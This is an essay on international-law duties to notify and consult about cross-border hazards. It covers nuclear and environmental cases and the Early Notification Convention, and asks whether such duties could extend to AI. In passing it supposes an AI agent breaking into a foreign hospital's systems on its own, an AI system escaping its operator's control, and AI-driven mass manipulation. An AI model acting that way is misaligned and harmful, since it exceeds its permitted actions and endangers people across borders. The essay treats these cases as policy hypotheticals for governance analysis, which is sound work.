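# Duties to Notify and Consult Other States About Cross-Border Hazards, and Whether They Could Work for AI

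## What international law means by a duty to notify and a duty to consult

International law sometimes requires a government to tell other states about a danger in its territory that could cross the border. It is an open question whether a similar duty applies to artificial intelligence (AI), and whether such a duty could work.

Governments have accepted duties to notify and consult mostly for physical hazards such as reactors, chemical plants, dams and epidemics. Two treaties are the usual models. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states negotiated in the months after the Chernobyl explosion, covers accidents. The 1991 Espoo Convention covers projects that a government has yet to approve, and gives neighbouring countries a part in the environmental assessment. Each treaty binds only the states that have joined it, but a less detailed body of general international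 law binds every state. AI has no comparable treaty, so the general law is the place to start.

### The basic terms

Suppose a government is deciding whether to license a chemical plant on a river a few kilometres upstream of the border. Its country is the *state of origin*, the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, the hazardous activity takes place. The country downstream is the *affected state*, meaning any state that the hazard has reached or is likely to reach. If the government tells the downstream country about the plant before approving it, that is *prior notification*. If a tank at the plant later bursts and the government warns the downstream country, that is *emergency notification*. Prior notification takes months and includes technical studies, while an emergency warning may be useless after a few hours and usually goes out before many of the facts are known.

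*Consultation* means talks in good faith about the risk and ways to reduce it. The downstream country must be heard, but it cannot block the plant. Under a *consent* rule, the plant could not go ahead until the downstream country agreed. States rarely accept a consent rule for activities on their own territory, and much of the case law is about preventing consultation from becoming a consent requirement.

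Any such duty needs a *trigger*, the condition that makes notification compulsory, and a *point of contact*, the office each state names to send and receive warnings. *Independent detection* means that other states discover an event through their own instruments or investigations, without being told by the state of origin. A government has less to gain from silence if it expects its neighbours to find out anyway.

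A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A *dangerous capability* is an AI model's ability to do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in critical software. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, under some legal definitions, nearly does.

### The duty to prevent harm, and due diligence

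The general law here is mostly customary international law, which consists of rules that bind all states because states consistently follow them and believe the law requires it. The central rule in this area is the no-harm rule, under which a state must prevent activities on its territory from doing significant damage in other states. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, a famous early application of the rule, a tribunal ordered that a Canadian smelter stop damaging the state of Washington with its fumes.

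The rule holds the state of origin to a standard of *due diligence*, which concerns how its government behaved, so the state is not automatically responsible whenever harm occurs. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law, describes this standard in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) as the care expected of a good government, in proportion to the hazard. In the Commission's account, a government must keep up with technological change and keep looking for activities that carry a serious risk, but it is not responsible for consequences nobody could have foreseen. Where private companies run the activity, the government must set up suitable regulation and apply it.

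The Commission cites two disputes that help clarify what counts as suitable. In the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, over Britain's duties as a neutral in the American Civil War, Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The arbitrators objected that a neutral state must amend its laws when they are insufficient. In 1986, after pollution from the Sandoz company reached the Rhine, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to exercise due diligence because it had not adequately regulated its pharmaceutical industry. By the same reasoning, a government that hosts frontier developers could hardly defend itself by arguing that its own laws gave it no power over them.

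### Corfu Channel: a duty to warn of what a state knows

A duty to prevent harm does not by itself require a state to warn others. The leading authority for a duty to warn is *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), decided by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania had known about them and had warned nobody.

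Albania answered that it had not known about the mines. The Court accepted that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knows everything that happens there. But a foreign victim cannot collect evidence on another state's coast, so the Court allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Several pieces of evidence suggested that Albania knew. It had watched the strait so closely that its batteries had fired towards British cruisers in May. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, with the minelayers at times within about 500 metres of the shore. When the Court's experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past a lookout point on a moonless night, observers on shore saw and heard it.

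The Court then distinguished two obligations. Albania had to notify shipping in general that a minefield existed, and it had to warn the particular ships heading into it. If somebody had laid the mines only the night before, there might not have been time for a general notice, but there was still time to warn the ships directly. A lookout reported the British ships at about 13:00, the first explosion came shortly before 15:00, and the authorities attempted nothing in between. The Court based both obligations on general principles rather than a treaty: "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others.

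The first of those grounds is the most attractive for AI because it is not specific to ships or the environment. The word "knowingly" is the difficulty, because a government that does not monitor the AI companies on its territory may know of nothing to disclose, and *Corfu Channel* alone does not require it to look. The due diligence duty to identify hazardous activities partly fills that gap, but a court would find it much harder to infer what a ministry knew about a company's data centre than what coastguards posted at a monastery could see.

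### Lake Lanoux: consultation without a veto

A dispute over water in the Pyrenees gave the duty to consult its legal shape. France planned to dam Lake Lanoux, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and send the water towards the river Ariège to generate electricity. The water naturally flowed into the river Carol and on into Spain, where 18,000 farmers used the river. France promised to return the full amount through a tunnel before the Carol reached Spain. Spain, which had been asking for a say since 1917, replied that France could not begin without Spain's agreement. An arbitral tribunal decided the dispute in 1957 in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)*.

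The Arbitral Tribunal found for France. It reasoned that requiring prior agreement would give one state a "right of veto" over what another did on its own territory, and that only clear and convincing evidence could justify so severe a restriction. It found no such evidence in the border treaty of 1866 or in customary law. France still had to consider every Spanish interest that the works might affect, including interests with no legal right behind them, and show that it genuinely wanted to reconcile them with its own. The tribunal said that a state would breach such a duty by, for example, breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally, disregarding agreed procedures, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

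A right to be heard can help a state even without a veto. After the award, France and Spain concluded a treaty, which the International Water Law Project publishes as *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, binding France's electricity company to return as much water as it diverted. Spain got in writing what it most needed, although France had offered the same thing before the arbitration began.

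### Pulp Mills and the San Juan river: assess first

Neither notification nor consultation helps if the state of origin never examines the risk. In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, despite strenuous Argentine objections. The mill began production in November 2007 (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). In its 2010 judgment, the ICJ held that environmental impact assessment was so widely accepted among states that general international law may now require it wherever an industrial project risks significant cross-border harm. In the same passage, reproduced in the Climate Litigation Database, the court added that the assessment must come before the project.

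Argentina won only on the procedural duties. The Court found that Uruguay had broken these duties under the river treaty by authorising the works without first informing the joint river commission, but it found no breach of the duties on pollution. It considered declaring the procedural breach a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept operating.

In 2015 the ICJ decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua and set out the order of the duties. A state must first determine whether its plan carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. If so, it must carry out a full impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the affected state and consult it in good faith, where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures. The later duties therefore depend on an initial judgement by the government with the strongest incentive to find no risk. Costa Rica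 built a road along the San Juan river, at the Nicaraguan border, without an assessment, and so broke the law before any question of notification arose. Nicaragua's dredging in the same river carried no such risk, so Nicaragua owed no assessment.

### The 2001 articles on prevention

The fullest statement of these duties is a set of nineteen articles that the International Law Commission issued with commentaries in 2001. The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered the project as special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the United Nations General Assembly "took note" of them, and no convention has followed. They bind states only to the extent that they restate customary international law, where a deadline of exactly six months, for instance, is hard to find.

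The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state. The International Law Commission explains that "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. Risk combines the probability of harm with its magnitude, so the definition covers both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster. Many warnings about advanced AI concern the second kind of risk.

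Article 8 requires prior notification. Once an assessment shows a risk, the state of origin must notify the state likely to be affected and give it the assessment and the available technical information behind it. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before making its decision. These duties apply to both private and public projects.

Under Article 9, the states must consult if any of them asks. They must agree on a time frame at the start and look for a solution that balances their interests fairly. If they cannot agree on a solution, the state of origin may go ahead with the activity, but it must still take the other states' interests into account. The commentary cites *Lake Lanoux* for the point that any other rule would give those states a veto.

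Under Article 11, a state that has not been notified can request notification if it has reasonable grounds and documents them. The state of origin must then notify it or give documented reasons for refusing. If those reasons do not satisfy the requesting state, the two must consult. During consultations, the state of origin must, if asked, take feasible precautions and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is the strongest power the text gives an affected state, but the state can use it only if it has discovered enough on its own to make a case.

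Article 14 allows the state of origin to withhold information vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, and information concerning intellectual property. The state must still share as much as it can, which according to the commentary includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. The Commission meant the exception to be narrow, and for a chemical plant it probably is. But a frontier AI model's training methods, internal test results and the details of a dangerous capability could each fall into at least one of these categories, so the state might have to share little beyond the general description.

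Under Article 17, the state of origin must warn the state likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay", meaning as soon as it learns of the emergency. It must use the fastest means it has and provide all relevant information available. In explaining the exception for secrets, the Commission ties it to prior notification, the exchange of information while an activity is running, and information for the public. It does not mention emergency warnings, so secrecy is arguably no excuse for failing to warn once the accident has happened.

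### "Physical consequences" and two AI examples

Article 1 excludes AI mainly by requiring that the harm come about through the "physical consequences" of the activity. The Commission wanted to leave out damage from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, because including it would have made the subject unmanageable. Under its commentary, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. For example, the articles cover the danger that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident, but not the possibility that somebody uses the weapons.

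An AI system running in one state might shut down a hospital's computers in another, causing patients to die. The deaths are physical enough to count as harm, but it is less clear that they came about in the physical way the articles require. If criminals directed the system at the hospital, the case resembles weapons taken out of the store, and the articles probably do not apply. If an AI agent broke in by itself while pursuing some harmless task, the case is much closer to the exploding depot, because the hazard lay in the system itself and nobody chose the result. A strict reader would still object that software lacks the relevant physical quality. An earlier draft of the commentary, which the International Law Commission circulated in June 2001, would have supported that objection. It required consequences that arise "in response to a natural law" and not from "an intervening policy decision",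 but the Commission dropped both phrases from the final text. It is therefore arguable that the articles can cover software, although the commentary's own examples are reservoirs, smelters and explosives.

Mass manipulation more clearly falls outside these articles. Suppose an AI system floods a foreign country with messages tailored to each recipient, and the messages swing an election or start a run on the banks. All the damage would result from what people came to believe and chose to do. However large it was, Article 8 would not require notice of the risk, and Article 17 would not require a warning of the event. A government that ran the campaign might break other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, but those rules would not oblige a government to report that a company on its territory had lost control of such a system.

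### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

The older cases involve a known source and a known neighbour. An AI model can do harm in a hundred countries at once, and several companies in several states may have contributed to it. Climate change also has many sources and harms many countries, and on 23 July 2025 the ICJ advised the General Assembly on what states owe one another over it. *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change, Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the environmental law group ELAW, reports that the Court held that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A state may be responsible if it fails to use regulation to limit the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, stresses that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. The Earth Negotiations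 Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the Court also rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties take precedence in defining what states owe.

An advisory opinion does not bind states, though a unanimous one carries great weight. After this one, a government would find it harder to argue that a harm falls outside the duty of prevention merely because it has many sources and its victims are spread across the world. The opinion does not resolve the problem of physical consequences, because greenhouse gases are as physical as smelter fumes and the duty that the Court described protects the environment. No international court has taken the further step of extending that duty to software. When harm is diffuse, it is also hard to know whom to notify. The 2001 commentary suggests that governments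 may pass information that concerns many states through an international organisation.

### Do states already have to regulate catastrophic AI risk?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue on other grounds that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They note that experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero. They contend that the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures against serious or irreversible harm, is a general principle of international law. They derive a positive duty to regulate from this principle and the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

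The weakest premise concerns the legal status of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal scope is still debated. According to ELAW, the ICJ used precaution in its climate opinion as a guide to interpreting other obligations, which is much weaker than treating it as an obligation in its own right. The appeal to the right to life also has a problem, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, and most of the people at risk from an AI model are outside it.

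The no-harm rule may support a similar conclusion more directly, since the 2001 articles already count a low probability of disaster as a risk that calls for diligence. This argument needs no theory of precaution, but it must show that the risks from AI meet the articles' requirement of "physical consequences". Under the no-harm rule, notification also follows from the assessment of risk, whereas a duty to regulate AI at home, even if a court accepted it, would not by itself require a government to tell anyone abroad what its regulators had found.

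## Chernobyl and the Early Notification Convention

The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl disaster only after other countries had detected it. In response, states turned the general duty to warn into a treaty for nuclear accidents, the Early Notification Convention, with named contacts, a list of data to send and a central office that passes warnings on. The convention is the closest existing model for an emergency warning about AI and has a four-decade record.

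### From the explosion to the Soviet statement

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, two explosions tore open reactor No. 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. *Iodide Prophylaxis in Poland After the Chernobyl Reactor Accident* (Nauman and Wolff, 1993) describes a cloud of fission products that rose to about 7,000 metres, followed by nine or ten days of further releases while the reactor's graphite burned. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours.

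The cloud reached Sweden on Sunday. The country had kept 25 permanent radiation stations running since the era of atmospheric weapons tests, and some of them recorded a rise that day. But according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the institute began to collect the stations' data systematically only on Monday morning, after an alarm from a nuclear power plant.

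That plant was Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm. Greenwald (1986), in *Deadly Meltdown*, puts the first sign of trouble at 9 a.m. on 28 April. A chronology published by Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, also gives 9:00 but appears to use Moscow time, which would make it about 7 a.m. in Sweden. A routine check had found radioactivity on the soles of a safety engineer's shoes. Monitors at the gate then sounded for employees leaving across open ground, although the reactor buildings and the chimney were clean. The managers assumed that one of their own reactors was leaking. They evacuated everyone they did not need, about 700 people by Laka's count, and prepared to shut a reactor down.

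The institute heard from Forsmark at around 10:00 and convened its emergency task force half an hour later. Finland and Denmark confirmed that they were also measuring raised radiation. At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of sensitive air samplers built to check compliance with nuclear test bans. Its staff analysed a filter just taken from the Stockholm station. The proportions of different radioactive substances showed that a reactor had failed, and the morning's weather data showed that the air had come from the direction of Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 13:00 they had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

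A Swedish meteorologist who worked on the tracing told the Kyiv Post that the Swedish embassy in Moscow then informed Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably occurred in the south-west of their country. The authorities denied it, and denied it again when the embassy asked that afternoon.

The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, reported the statement from the official news agency TASS, which said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that measures were under way, that the injured were receiving aid and that the government had set up a commission. The statement contained no radiation readings, forecast or advice to anyone downwind. TASS added that the United States had recorded 2,300 nuclear accidents and faults.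 A White House spokesman said that Washington had apparently received no word through diplomatic channels.

### What the neighbours lost

Poland provides the best evidence of the harm the delay caused. Jaworowski reports in *The first four weeks* (1986) that early on 28 April a monitoring station at Mikołajki, in the north-east, recorded a 700-fold rise in the radioactivity of the air. An air filter collected in Warsaw at 13:00 showed that the radioactivity came from a reactor. Polish scientists therefore knew almost as early as the Swedes that a reactor had failed, but they could not know how badly it was damaged or how long the release would last. Nauman and Wolff report that the government's commission had to plan for the worst case because it had no reliable information from the Soviets.

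The urgent decision was whether to give people potassium iodide. The thyroid gland absorbs and stores iodine, so a child who breathes or drinks radioactive iodine-131 receives a concentrated dose there. Potassium iodide fills the gland with ordinary iodine and keeps out much of the radioactive form, but it works best if taken before exposure or very soon after. Poland began handing it out on the evening of 29 April and reached about 10.5 million children and 7 million adults within days. Nauman and Wolff calculate that in the more exposed provinces the iodide reduced a child's thyroid dose by 40% if the child took it on 29 April, 25% on 30 April, 12% on 1 May and only 8% on 2 May. They estimate that a prompt warning from the Soviet authorities might have raised the protection to 53% if it had gained Poland 24 hours, and to 67% if it had gained 48.

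These figures come from a model of radiation doses and do not count illnesses. A follow-up of some 34,500 people found no childhood thyroid cancers in the first four years, although Nauman and Wolff considered it too early to draw conclusions. Moscow was not responsible for the whole delay. According to Polskie Radio, Poland's communist authorities also left the public uninformed for many hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Yugoslavia and Romania Take Steps on Fallout* reported at the time that Romanian state television first mentioned raised radiation almost a week after the accident. It also reported that the World Health Organization accused the Soviet Union of failing to inform neighbouring countries about the possible health hazards.

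The Soviet silence did much less harm in Sweden. The Swedish institute judged that the doses people received while the cloud passed were negligible, and it never recommended iodine. Its main protective measure was to keep dairy cows off the grass, and there was still time to do that. The same silence deprived one neighbour of a large part of its best protection, while its main effect on Sweden was an unnecessary evacuation. The value of a warning depends on what the recipient can do with the extra hours. For AI, the equivalent of iodide might be disconnecting a hospital's network or installing a software patch, and for some harms there may be no equivalent.

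### How states agreed a treaty in four months

Governments had considered such a treaty after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency assistance. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that governments expected a binding treaty to take too long and decided to begin with advisory rules. In 1985 the IAEA, the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, issued voluntary guidelines on which events to report and what information to exchange. The Soviet Union therefore broke no treaty by staying silent when reactor No. 4 exploded, though it arguably broke the broader duty to warn that the International Court of Justice recognised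 in *Corfu Channel*.

The negotiators used the guidelines as a starting point. On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's Board of Governors called for a group of government experts to draft two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (IAEA, 1986) records that experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and adopted both texts by consensus. A special session of the IAEA General Conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

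The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a state could consent by signing. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day, and the Convention took effect on 27 October, fully binding only those three countries. Twelve others, including the Soviet Union, China, the United Kingdom and both German states, declared when they signed that they would apply it provisionally, and in early October the IAEA issued its *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986). The Soviet Union ratified the Convention that December, before the United States (1988), France (1989) and the United Kingdom (1990).

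The drafters reached consensus partly by leaving some proposals out. Several delegations wanted the duty to cover more kinds of accident. According to the IAEA's record of the special session, Indonesia argued that the scope should be as wide as possible. The experts attached alternative proposals to their report without adopting them. Cameron (1988), an early legal commentator, called the two conventions a considerable achievement but also saw in them the states' determination to keep national control of nuclear matters.

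### Which accidents trigger the duty

Article 1 of the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986) sets three conditions that must be met to trigger the duty to notify.

1. The accident involves a listed facility or activity of a state party, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control.
2. Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
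3. The material has crossed or may cross an international border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The list in the first condition covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", plants that make or process nuclear fuel, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive isotopes used in medicine, industry, farming and research, and isotopes that power space objects. Accidents count whether the operator is private or a government, which is a useful precedent for AI, where companies run most of the hazardous activity.

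Much of the Convention's wording favours early warning. The duty to notify can arise before radiation crosses the border, or even before it leaves the plant. But the Convention never defines "radiological safety significance". It sets no dose, concentration in the air or point on a severity scale. A government with a leaking reactor must therefore estimate how much will escape, where the wind will take it and whether the result would matter abroad, all in the first hours, when it knows least. It can conclude in good faith that the duty does not apply, or do so in bad faith with little risk of being proved wrong.

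Some governments objected to this condition when they joined. In declarations recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*), Italy and Saudi Arabia argue that states should report every accident, including those whose effects stay within their own borders. Their rule would produce many more notices about minor events, but the government reporting an accident would no longer have to judge whether its effects could cross a border, which is the hardest judgement and the one that government has the most reason to get wrong.

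### Nuclear weapons and voluntary notice

Article 1's list does not include nuclear weapons or weapon tests. Article 3 allows but does not require states to give notice of accidents outside Article 1. India complained in its declaration that this omission made the Convention defective, because fallout from a weapons accident would do the same damage as fallout from a power plant. Mauritius also regretted the omission.

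The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) responded to the complaint by declaring that they were ready to report other accidents that could have radiological effects across borders. The United Kingdom repeated its promise when it ratified the convention, and specifically included military facilities and equipment.

It is less clear how binding these promises are. Egypt and Sri Lanka described them as voluntary. India called them solemn assurances and wrote that it gives public declarations of state policy the same validity as other international commitments. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA take a similar view to India's, writing that the five states accepted an "obligation" that implicitly extends to military facilities. A future AI agreement would probably involve the same compromise, since governments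 are unlikely to accept a compulsory duty to report accidents with military AI. The nuclear precedent suggests that they might make political promises instead, and that other governments would then dispute how binding those promises are.

### What the state of origin must send, and to whom

Article 2 divides the warning into two steps. The state of origin must first notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be "physically affected", and must do so "forthwith". This notice need only give the accident's nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. Two IAEA officials, Flakus and Johnson (1998), paraphrase "forthwith" as immediately in *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*. The state must then "promptly" supply whatever information it has that would help the others limit the consequences.

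Article 5 specifies that information:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the general character of the release, including its quantity, composition and height
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
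- how the release is likely to behave over time

The state of origin must add to this information at suitable intervals until the emergency ends. It has to share only the data it has at the time, so it cannot use an ongoing investigation to justify silence. On 28 April, the Polish commission was trying to find out almost everything on the list. The drafters could write the list because physicists already knew what determines where fallout goes and what it does to people. Nobody has an equally settled list for an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, although some candidates are obvious, such as which computer systems it has entered and how to detect it.

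Recipients may use the information without restriction unless the state of origin provides it in confidence. The Convention has no exception that allows a state to withhold the listed data for national security or commercial secrecy, unlike the International Law Commission's later articles on prior notification.

Under Article 4, the IAEA must immediately pass any notification it receives to all parties, its member states, any other state that may be physically affected and the relevant international organisations. It must also supply the follow-up data to any party, member state or relevant organisation that asks. A state of origin can therefore meet its duty with one message to the IAEA, and countries that never joined the Convention still receive the warning.

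Article 6 also requires the state of origin to respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for more information or for talks on how to limit the damage there. These talks give the affected state no say over whether the reactor should have been built or may restart. Those questions fall under rules on prior notification and, in several European disputes, the Espoo Convention.

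Article 7 requires every party to name a point of contact that is always available, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date. The lack of such a contact mattered on 28 April 1986, when Sweden had to make inquiries through its embassy and the Soviet officials it reached denied that anything had happened.

Article 8, a little-noticed clause, provides for independent detection. It covers any party that has no nuclear activities of its own but borders a country outside the Convention with an active nuclear programme. If such a party asks, the IAEA must study how it could set up a radiation monitoring system. The drafters evidently did not expect every government to give warning, and they wanted the neighbours of countries outside the Convention to have their own instruments.

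### No deadline, no referee and no penalty

The Convention's only deadline is "forthwith", with no limit in hours, even though the Polish figures show how much a single day can matter. The state of origin alone decides whether an accident meets the trigger. The IAEA relays notices, but the Convention gives it no power to declare that a state owes one, inspect the site or find a breach. The Convention also sets no penalty for failing to notify.

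In principle, a court could fill some of these gaps. Under Article 11, if the parties to a dispute cannot settle it within a year, any of them may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But states may opt out of this procedure, and more than 35 parties have done so in whole or in part, including China, France, Russia and the United States. The United Kingdom is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that accepts it in full. Even where the procedure applies, a judgment would come years after the fallout.

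The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the Convention, four of them international organisations, and marks 31 as countries with at least one nuclear power plant in operation. Kyrgyzstan was the most recent to join, in September 2025, according to Overheid.nl. North Korea signed in 1986 and promised to apply the Convention provisionally, but has never ratified it. Membership is probably broad because the obligations are modest, since a state gives up very little by joining a treaty under which it judges its own compliance.

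### The European Union's wider trigger

In December 1987 the European Community adopted a second system for its members, now known as ECURIE (European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange). Its main trigger is different. A member state must notify the European Commission, and the other members likely to be affected, when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its public in a radiological emergency. The emergency may be an accident on its own territory or abnormal radioactivity it has detected from a source elsewhere.

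It is much easier to establish whether a government has ordered an evacuation or told people to stay indoors than whether a release "could be of radiological safety significance" abroad. The Soviet Union evacuated Pripyat, beside the Chernobyl plant, on 27 April 1986. Under a rule like ECURIE's, that decision alone would have required the Soviet Union to give notice a day before Forsmark's alarm, whatever its officials believed about the wind. The ECURIE rule also requires countries that receive fallout to report what they find, so the system does not depend entirely on the state of origin.

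This trigger has its own weakness, because a government that fails to protect its own people has no duty to notify other states. It also works less well for hazards that call for no visible public measures. For example, if a frontier developer lost control of a model, its state might respond entirely inside a data centre.

European governments have also used the system for events below the threshold. On 4 June 2008 Slovenia sent an ECURIE alert after coolant leaked inside its Krško nuclear plant, and the Commission passed it to every member state. The operator shut the reactor down and no radioactivity escaped. Some governments and newspapers thought the alarm was excessive, but the episode showed that a warning could reach governments across the continent within hours.

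### Fukushima: notice without enough information

The worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Japanese authorities reported to the IAEA on the first day, and television showed the explosions that followed. Nobody accused Japan of hiding the accident, but there were complaints about the quality and speed of its later reports. Within days the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, himself a Japanese diplomat, publicly asked Tokyo for more timely and detailed information.

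In early April the operator released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the Pacific to make room for far more radioactive water. South Korea protested that it had received no notice beforehand. Japan maintained that the discharge posed no significant danger to other countries. The dispute depended on the meaning of the same undefined phrase in the trigger, and nothing in the Convention could resolve it.

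In June 2011 the news report *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, which covered the IAEA's own review, said that Japan had never implemented the agency's convention on nuclear emergencies. This is poor evidence that Japan failed to give notice, because the report describes the convention as one that governs cooperation between the IAEA and states that may need help. That description fits the companion treaty on assistance, not the one on notification.

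### Two accidents that other countries had to work out

In late September and October 2017, monitoring stations in most of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. Concentrations ranged from fractions of a microbecquerel to more than 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. These levels were harmless. In 1986, Jaworowski's colleagues had measured 550 becquerels per cubic metre at Mikołajki from all beta-emitting substances together, thousands of times as much. But the ruthenium had spread across a continent, so the release at its source must have been large.

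No government reported an accident, even after the IAEA asked its members for data. In 2019 the French scientist Olivier Masson and a large group of colleagues published more than 1,300 measurements from across Europe and beyond. They concluded from the pattern of concentrations and the chemistry of the particles that the release had probably come from the southern Urals, during an advanced stage of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. The Mayak complex, which reprocesses fuel, is in that region. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any accident at its plants, although Russia's own weather service had recorded raised ruthenium levels near Mayak.

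If the researchers are right, a Russian reprocessing plant had a serious accident that Russia never acknowledged. Even so, Russia may not have broken the Convention. Article 1 covers reprocessing plants, and the material certainly crossed borders, but Russia could argue that the amounts were too small to have radiological safety significance for any other state. The better reply is that the Convention covers releases that *could* have such significance, and a plant operator can hardly have known on the first day that the wind would dilute the material so well. No tribunal will decide between these arguments, because Russia has opted out of compulsory settlement.

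The second case was an explosion on 8 August 2019 at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, which killed at least five people. The defence ministry first described an accident with a liquid-fuelled rocket engine. Rosatom then announced that its staff had died while working on an isotope power source. Russia's weather service recorded a brief rise in radiation to between 4 and 16 times the normal level in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. The United States later said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

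The two explanations have different legal consequences. If the device contained a reactor, it falls within "any nuclear reactor wherever located". A military isotope source is probably outside the list, which mentions isotopes only for civilian uses and for space objects. In that case, only the Soviet promise of 1986 applied. Other countries could not tell whether Russia owed them a notice without already knowing the facts that the notice would contain.

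Nyonoksa also showed that international monitoring can depend on the cooperation of the state where an accident happens. In the days after the explosion, several Russian stations in the international network that monitors nuclear tests stopped transmitting data, and Russia said that sending it was voluntary. Sweden had detected the Chernobyl release in 1986 with instruments on its own soil. An AI incident may leave no trace comparable to ruthenium in an air filter, and much of the evidence would be in the logs of a company in the state of origin.

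### Notices from a war zone

Ukraine has reported more often than any other state in recent years, in wartime conditions that the drafters hardly considered. On 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale Russian invasion, it informed the IAEA that armed forces had seized the Chernobyl site. On 4 March it reported a fire at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Europe's largest, after fighting there, and said that radiation levels had not changed. Since then it has reported shelling, lost power lines and, in February 2025, a drone strike on the shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor. The IAEA has published this information in a long series of updates that continued into 2026.

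Most of these messages concern danger and not an actual release, so many of them probably go beyond what Article 2 requires. Ukraine had a strong reason to send them, because it wanted the world to know what was happening at its plants. The war also makes it less clear who owes the warning. Russian forces have held Zaporizhzhia since March 2022, but the plant is on Ukrainian territory. Article 1 refers to activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", so it could apply to both governments. The IAEA has kept its own experts at the plant since September 2022, so other countries don't have to rely on either side's account.

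*Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, a yearbook report on the separate 1994 treaty on power plant safety, records that parties to that treaty were updating their emergency plans because of the war, with a focus on cross-border effects. The parties also recalled the two 1986 conventions.

### Has any state formally invoked the Convention?

Accounts differ on this, largely because the word "invoke" fits the Convention badly. A state in difficulty can invoke the assistance convention by asking for help. Under the notification convention, the state of origin complies by sending the information, and no article requires its message to cite the Convention or concede that the accident triggers the duty to notify. A government may report an event because it believes Article 2 obliges it to, because Article 3 permits it to, or because its regulators usually do, and the message can look the same in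 all three cases.

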